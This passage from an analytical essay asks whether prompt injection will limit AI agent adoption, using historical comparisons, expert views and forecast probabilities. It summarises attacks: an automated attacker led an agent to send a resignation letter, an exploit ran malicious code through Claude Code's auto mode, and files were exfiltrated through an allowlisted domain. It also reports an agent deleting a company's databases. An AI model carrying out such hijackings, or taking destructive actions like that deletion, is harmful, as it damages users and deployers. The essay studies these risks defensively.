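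Vigna (2004), in *Mobile Agents*, gave ten reasons why mobile agents failed, several of them about security. A malicious computer could alter a visiting agent so that it worked for someone else while its owner got the blame, which Vigna called "brainwashing". An agent could not hide a password from the computer it was running on. But Vigna also considered mobile agents slow, hard to design and hard to test.

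Carzaniga and colleagues, who include Vigna, later judged that security was "arguably" the primary reason that mobile agents failed. They also noted that nobody had found an important use for mobile agents, and could not tell whether the lack of a secure system was the cause or the effect. Specialists with a decade of experience in the field couldn't settle this question, so outsiders are unlikely to settle it for products that companies abandoned privately. Unlike mobile agents, AI agents already have many users.

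Adoption figures can also hide how security affected products that succeeded. For example, browsers don't let one website's pages read what another website displays. That restriction has prevented many thefts but also some useful services, and neither effect shows up in the number of people using the web. Counts of companies that use agents similarly don't show what security restrictions keep those agents from doing.

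Comparisons within a single technology are less prone to this bias. Office still runs trusted macros but blocks those from strangers, and Estonia votes online while most of the United States doesn't. The technology is much the same on both sides of each comparison, so it is easier to see what made the difference.

### Where agents fit

The table compares the earlier cases with three kinds of agent. The entries for agents are judgements based on how people use them now.

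| Technology | Could losses be reversed? | Who paid? | Could one attack hit many victims? | Was there a substitute? | Was there a technical fix? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Outages yes, leaks no | Customers and people in their records | Yes | Companies' own servers | Partial | Spread |
| Web applications | Repairs yes, leaks no | Companies, banks and people in their records | Yes | Phone, post and shops | Yes, for SQL injection | Spread |
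| Online card payment | Usually | Shops and banks | Yes | Phone and post orders | Partial | Spread |
| Applets, ActiveX and Flash | Partly | Users and employers | Yes | Web standards, later | Partial | Abandoned |
| Office macros from the internet | Partly | Users and employers | Yes | Macros from trusted sources | No, only blocking | Restricted |
| Internet voting | No | The public | Yes | Paper ballots | No | Mostly prevented, except in Estonia |
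| Coding agents | Code yes, stolen secrets no | Employers and their customers | Yes | An agent with no internet access | Partial | Widely used |
| Email agents | Rarely | Employers and people in their records | Yes | An agent that only drafts replies | For routine tasks | Usually supervised |
| Payment agents | Card payments usually, bank transfers often not | Unclear | Yes | An agent that prepares payments for approval | For known payees | Too early to tell |

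Attacks could hit many victims in all six cases, so that feature alone doesn't explain the differences between them. Every case also had a substitute, but some substitutes were better than others. Paper ballots already worked well for most voters, and websites could drop Flash without losing much, but companies that gave up web applications would have lost their online customers. Insecurity seems to have decided the outcome mainly where people could give up the insecure product without losing much, or where one successful attack could do irreparable damage. Six cases are too few to establish such a rule, and Estonia is an exception.

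Coding agents look most like web applications. They are valuable, and developers can undo most changes to code. An agent without internet access is safer but can't look up documentation or install packages. If the comparison holds, coding agents will continue to spread while attackers continue to hijack some of them. Stolen credentials are the weak point, as they were at Cline.

Email agents have more in common with Office macros. A company could let its agent act freely on colleagues' messages but only draft replies to outsiders. This rule would be easy to apply because the company's email system already labels most messages as internal or external. A support desk would lose much of the benefit, because nearly all its messages come from outsiders. Companies with support desks therefore have a stronger reason to let agents act on outsiders' messages than anyone had to accept strangers' macros,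 even though leaked customer records can't be recalled.

Whether people let agents make payments depends most on who bears the loss when an agent is hijacked. In April 2025 Visa and Mastercard both announced systems that let agents pay by card, using special credentials that the card network can recognise and limit. If banks refund victims of hijacked agents as they refund victims of stolen cards, people may let agents shop for them long before prompt injection is solved. But the American limit on cardholders' liability applies only to unauthorised use, and a bank could argue that a customer who gave an agent a card had authorised what it bought.

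Priya, the bookseller, would have even less protection, because she pays suppliers by bank transfer, and banks often can't recover a transfer once the thief has moved the money. Fraud screening would also help her less. Banks catch many stolen cards because thieves use unfamiliar devices or shop in unusual places, but a hijacked agent would pay from her account with its usual login. The best remaining warning sign might be a payee she has never paid before, but real new suppliers would trigger that warning too.

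## What do experts and forecasters expect, and do their arguments hold?

Most earlier software spread despite its security flaws, but companies could often fix a flaw after an attack. Several security specialists expect agents to be different, because nobody knows how to fix prompt injection. Others think that developers have nearly fixed it, that the real problem is the access companies give their agents, or that organisations change too slowly for security to matter much yet.

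### Those who expect injection to last

Willison regards even a defence that stops 99% of attacks as a failure. He thinks the only reliable protection is to remove one part of the lethal trifecta. The easiest part to remove is usually the agent's ability to send data out.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote of prompt injection in August, in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". In a later essay, which Willison (2025) quoted, Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued that attempts to separate trusted text from the rest only give attackers new openings. For example, attackers include the same delimiters that developers put around outside text, or claim the higher rank when developers rank some instructions above others.

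In January 2026 Schneier, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, called injection "an unsolvable problem" for agents, but also said it was unknown whether a model could be immune to it. The second statement is easier to defend, because he blames part of the problem on training choices that developers can change, such as making models eager to please. For now he expects that an agent can have only two of three qualities, which are speed, intelligence and security. An AI system at a drive-through restaurant, for example, should handle only food orders and refer everything else to a manager. Many restaurants could use such a system without giving it much power.

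OpenAI also expects prompt injection to persist, but is more hopeful about managing it. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) compares injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI trained an automated attacker that could test each attack in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning before finalizing it. One of the attacker's emails made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains its agent to resist the attacks it finds this way, and hopes to stay ahead of outsiders, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

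OpenAI wants people to be able to trust its agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Employers give such colleagues access to customer records even though some will eventually fall for a scam, so OpenAI's statement does not imply that injection will be the binding constraint. But in the meantime, OpenAI advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible and to avoid broad requests, such as dealing with all their email. Users who follow that advice limit the depth of their adoption.

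### Did the 2026 test results change anyone's mind?

Press coverage changed tone quickly. In December 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* presented OpenAI's statement as casting doubt on the whole vision of AI agents. Seven months later, the site reported that Opus 5 might have solved the problem in browsers.

Some Anthropic staff went further. Willison quotes Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, as saying the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" and that the risk was far lower than with an average human reviewer. Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that Anthropic should have called its post on auto mode "defeating the lethal trifecta". But human reviewers are a low standard, since the testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Within weeks, the stronger version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in every coding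 scenario, even with safeguards on.

Willison was not convinced. On 27 August he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that made Claude Code run malicious code in auto mode. Rehberger said the attack worked 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude detected the intrusion and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

A reader then pointed out that Claude had not followed any hidden instructions, so this was not a typical prompt injection, and Willison agreed. Rehberger's finding therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures on injection, though losing passwords this way could harm a company just as much. Willison also agreed with Rehberger that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox. In November he released tools that run an agent's code in one, limit which websites that code can contact and keep passwords out of the agent's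 reach.

### Is the weakness in the model or in its permissions?

RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, puts the opposing view this way: "The model is rarely the weak point. The workflow is." Developers often give an agent broad access to get a demonstration working quickly, then leave that access in place. RK argues that a better model would not solve such problems. That is true of excessive permissions and missing logs, but the first problem on RK's list is injection through documents and web pages, which a more resistant model would reduce.

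Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), instead calls injection an unsolved architectural problem that could hamper AI development. Like Schneier, Fogel blames the lack of a reliable boundary between trusted and untrusted text.

The two views can lead to the same precautions. RK recommends narrow permissions, human approval for consequential actions and treating all outside text as suspect. If a company takes those steps because its model follows instructions planted in outside text, injection is limiting how deeply it uses agents, even if the company calls this a workflow problem.

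### Will organisations change more slowly than the technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool built on it (innovation) and persuading law firms to adopt the tool (diffusion). Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions and regulation make diffusion in safety-critical fields lag decades behind what the technology can do.

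They also worry about reliability. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that they co-wrote a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because it has lagged behind accuracy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against changing one's view of AI's future because of one product, as some people did when GPT-5 disappointed them. The same warning applies to anyone who took the release of Opus 5 to mean that prompt injection was solved.

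Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that diffusion will take decades concerns work in which failures have serious consequences. Large companies have taken up agents within about two years, but this doesn't contradict the claim because their adoption has mostly been broad rather than deep. Slow institutions and prompt injection also partly overlap as explanations, since a bank may take years to approve an agent partly because its regulator is worried about attacks.

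### The case in five premises

A complete argument that injection will be the binding constraint needs five premises:

1. Adaptive attackers will keep succeeding some of the time.
2. Valuable work needs the full lethal trifecta.
3. Attackers will exploit this at scale.
4. The companies that deploy agents bear the losses.
5. No other limit binds first.

Few specialists dispute that some attacks will keep succeeding. Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian titled a paper *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, according to HOL's *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026* (2026). The best argument that this needn't limit adoption is that companies don't need to stop every attack, since they already employ people who fall for phishing. One reply is that copies of an agent, unlike employees, tend to fall for the same trick. Even so, the success of some attacks isn't enough to make injection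 the binding constraint. Attacks must succeed often enough to make it unprofitable to give agents the access in question, and that is much less certain.

It is also doubtful that valuable work needs the full trifecta. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests through which ChatGPT could leak data. Willison welcomed it because the limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could fool. If agents can still do most jobs under such limits, companies can prevent most data theft and keep most of the agents' value. But OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode made ChatGPT somewhat less useful and was not meant for everyone. OpenAI also acknowledges that an injection could still distort an answer.

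Such limits can also have gaps. In January, researchers at Prompt Armor found a way to get files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, through a web domain on its approved list. Separately, Ayush Paul extracted a user's name, city and employer from Claude's chat product despite rules on which pages it could open. Anthropic has since closed that gap. The premise probably holds for a support desk but not for much coding, which an agent can do in a sandbox.

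Attackers may also find easier ways to make money. *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (Jagielski, 2025) asked about two dozen researchers, most of them specialists in machine learning security, what harm they expected that year. Javier Rando of ETH Zurich replied that injection was slow and gave attackers little sign of whether it was working, so other attacks would be more profitable. Automation weakens this argument. Willison reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, found attackers probing his website for a flaw about ten minutes after developers had shared the fix for discussion. That flaw was in ordinary software, but attackers could also automate writing and testing injections. Their potential profit will also grow as companies give agents more access.

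The premise about who bears the losses is only partly true. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers, deployers, tool providers and users share responsibility for agent security. A deployer that can pass the losses from a hijacking to someone else has less reason to restrict its agent. Its reputation may not suffer much either, since Gartner (2026) observes that markets, regulators and customers increasingly treat cyberattacks as inevitable. But a company whose agent pays a thief from the company's account loses that money directly. Some companies also react strongly to small embarrassments. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers got it to use foul language.

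The hardest premise to defend is that no other limit will constrain adoption first. Gartner (2025) found that 45% of marketing technology leaders with agents in pilots or production thought vendors' agents fell short of promised performance. Half said their organisation lacked the technology and data to deploy agents. In Jagielski's poll, one argument for not worrying about injection was that models would do more harm by "just being dumb". An agent later caused this kind of harm when it deleted PocketOS's databases.

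A counterargument is that these limits are loosening. Gartner's survey is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. Reliability has improved most in coding, where developers have responded to better agents by removing checks, even though researchers keep demonstrating attacks. So even there, injection doesn't yet appear to be taking over as the limit on adoption.

### What forecasters predicted

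In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or "inadequate risk controls". Only inadequate risk controls could include prompt injection, and Gartner lists the three causes as alternatives, so the forecast could come true even if no company cancelled a project over security. Gartner mostly attributed the cancellations to hype and the limited ability of current models. It said that models could not yet pursue complex business goals on their own, and that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did.

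Gartner has changed its explanation for a forecast about enterprise breaches. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* (2024) reports the original version, in which 25% of breaches would stem from abuse of AI agents by outsiders or malicious insiders. In June 2026 Gartner again predicted 25% by 2028, but now blamed poor control of machine identities (the accounts that software uses) and policies that ignore context, which is close to RK's view. Under this wording, a breach by a thief who operated an agent with a stolen login would probably count, even without prompt injection.

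In May, Gartner (2026) made the forecast closest to the question of depth. It predicted that 40% of enterprises would "demote or decommission" autonomous agents by 2027, but only after incidents had revealed gaps in governance. Those incidents could be hijackings, but they could equally be mistakes, such as an agent deleting a database.

Gartner (2026) expects agent adoption to keep broadening even as security incidents become more common. It forecasts that spending on agent software will rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $376.3 billion in 2027. It also predicts that by 2028 a quarter of companies' generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9% in 2025, and that incidents involving custom-built AI applications will take up half of companies' incident response effort.

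None of those forecasts has reached its deadline, but one about how widely agents are adopted will at the end of this month. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026. Two months earlier, it had predicted that 33% of enterprise software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Either Gartner raised its expectations sharply or it was counting different things. Vendors can also help the forecast come true by relabelling their chatbots as agents, which Gartner calls "agent washing".

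In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted that coding agent security would suffer a "Challenger disaster" within a year, referring to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after its managers had grown used to a known risk. In the worst version, an injection would spread from one developer's computer to another through the software packages they publish. Willison admitted that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing injection attack, and that it never happens.

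With less than a month left, Willison's prediction has not clearly come true. The altered version of Cline in February came closest but did little damage. No account of the Binance theft, which did enormous damage, describes an injection. Willison's reasoning also makes his prediction hard to test, because a year without a disaster could mean either that agents are safe or that people are growing careless before one happens.

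Most researchers in Jagielski's poll named malicious code or stolen data as the worst outcome they expected in 2025. Several expected little harm. Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University guessed that damages would stay below $10 million because people would not give agents broad enough access. The public record fits this guess, though it excludes any losses that companies kept quiet. If Zhang was also right about the reason, losses could rise once companies grant agents more access.

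On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions, two markets give probabilities by year. One is Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, which also covers prompt injection. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, and to qualify it need only be about as hard to attack as Linux or the Chrome browser. The other is Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which counts each death as a $10 million loss. The first market's probabilities date from September 2025 and the second's from July 2025.

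| By the end of | Open-weight model reliably withstands attacks | AI causes $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22% | 15% |
| 2026 | 51% | 34% |
| 2027 | 57% | 45% |
| 2028 | 76% | 53% |
| 2029 | 83% | 55% |

The 51% chance of a resistant model by the end of 2026 now looks much too high. The most resistant models in September's tests came from Anthropic and are not open-weight, and the stronger Shade still beat them. Very few people had traded in that market, so its figures are weak evidence. The Binance theft far exceeded the other market's $1 billion threshold, but nobody has established that the loss was a direct consequence of an AI system's actions or that it would not have happened without AI, and the market requires both.

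Some related forecasts cover attacks or accidents more broadly. In July 2025, traders in Manifold's *Computer-use AI agent gets scammed / falls victim to a phishing attack* (2025) gave this an 86% chance of happening by the end of the year, but a single agent giving away a password would have counted. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, posted on the forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. In Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, forecasters gave an 80% chance of a malfunction that kills at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of damage.

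These questions all cover harm, and none covers whether companies would respond by restricting their agents. Companies kept building web applications despite costly SQL injection attacks, so even an accurate forecast of losses would not show how widely agents will be adopted.

### A small probability tree

The table puts a probability on each premise to show which ones matter most. It covers two questions about the end of 2028: whether injection will be the main limit on giving agents full access to data and actions (depth), and whether it will be the main limit on using agents at all (breadth). The numbers are invented for illustration. The table uses the stronger form of the first premise, and each probability assumes that the premises above it hold. The "if certain" columns show the overall probability if the premise in that row were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

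| Premise | Depth | Depth result if certain | Breadth | Breadth result if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates stay high enough to matter | 80% | 12% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Valuable work needs the full trifecta | 60% | 15% | 10% | 7.7% |
| Attackers exploit this at scale | 60% | 15% | 60% | 1.3% |
| Deployers bear the losses | 80% | 12% | 80% | 1.0% |
| No other limit binds first | 40% | 23% | 20% | 3.8% |
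| **All five** | **9%** | | **0.8%** | |

The result for depth is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 9%. The least likely premise has the most room to change the result. For depth, that premise is that no other limit binds first, and making it certain would raise the result to 23%. For breadth, the least likely premise is that the full trifecta is needed, because most companies can find some use for an agent that reads only their own files.

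Someone much more pessimistic about security might give the first four premises 95%, 80%, 90% and 90%, which multiply to about 62%. With 40% for the last premise, that unreliability, cost, law and organisational habits will not bind first, the result for depth is still only 25%. This pessimist would need to give the last premise more than 81% to think injection more likely than not to be the binding constraint. So Willison and Schneier could be right about attacks, and injection might still not be the main limit.

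The 9% could easily be too low, because the premises tend to be true together. Attacks at scale are most likely once agents are reliable enough for companies to have given them wide access, so if such attacks happen, the other limits are more likely to have loosened. Raising the last probability from 40% to 60% to account for this would bring the result for depth to 14%.

The tree also leaves out the possibility that companies restrict their agents because they fear attacks that never come in large numbers. In the depth column, attackers fail to exploit injection at scale 40% of the time. If companies held back out of fear in 30% of those cases, the 9% would rise by about two percentage points. A widely reported theft could make such fear much more common, even if injection had little to do with the theft.
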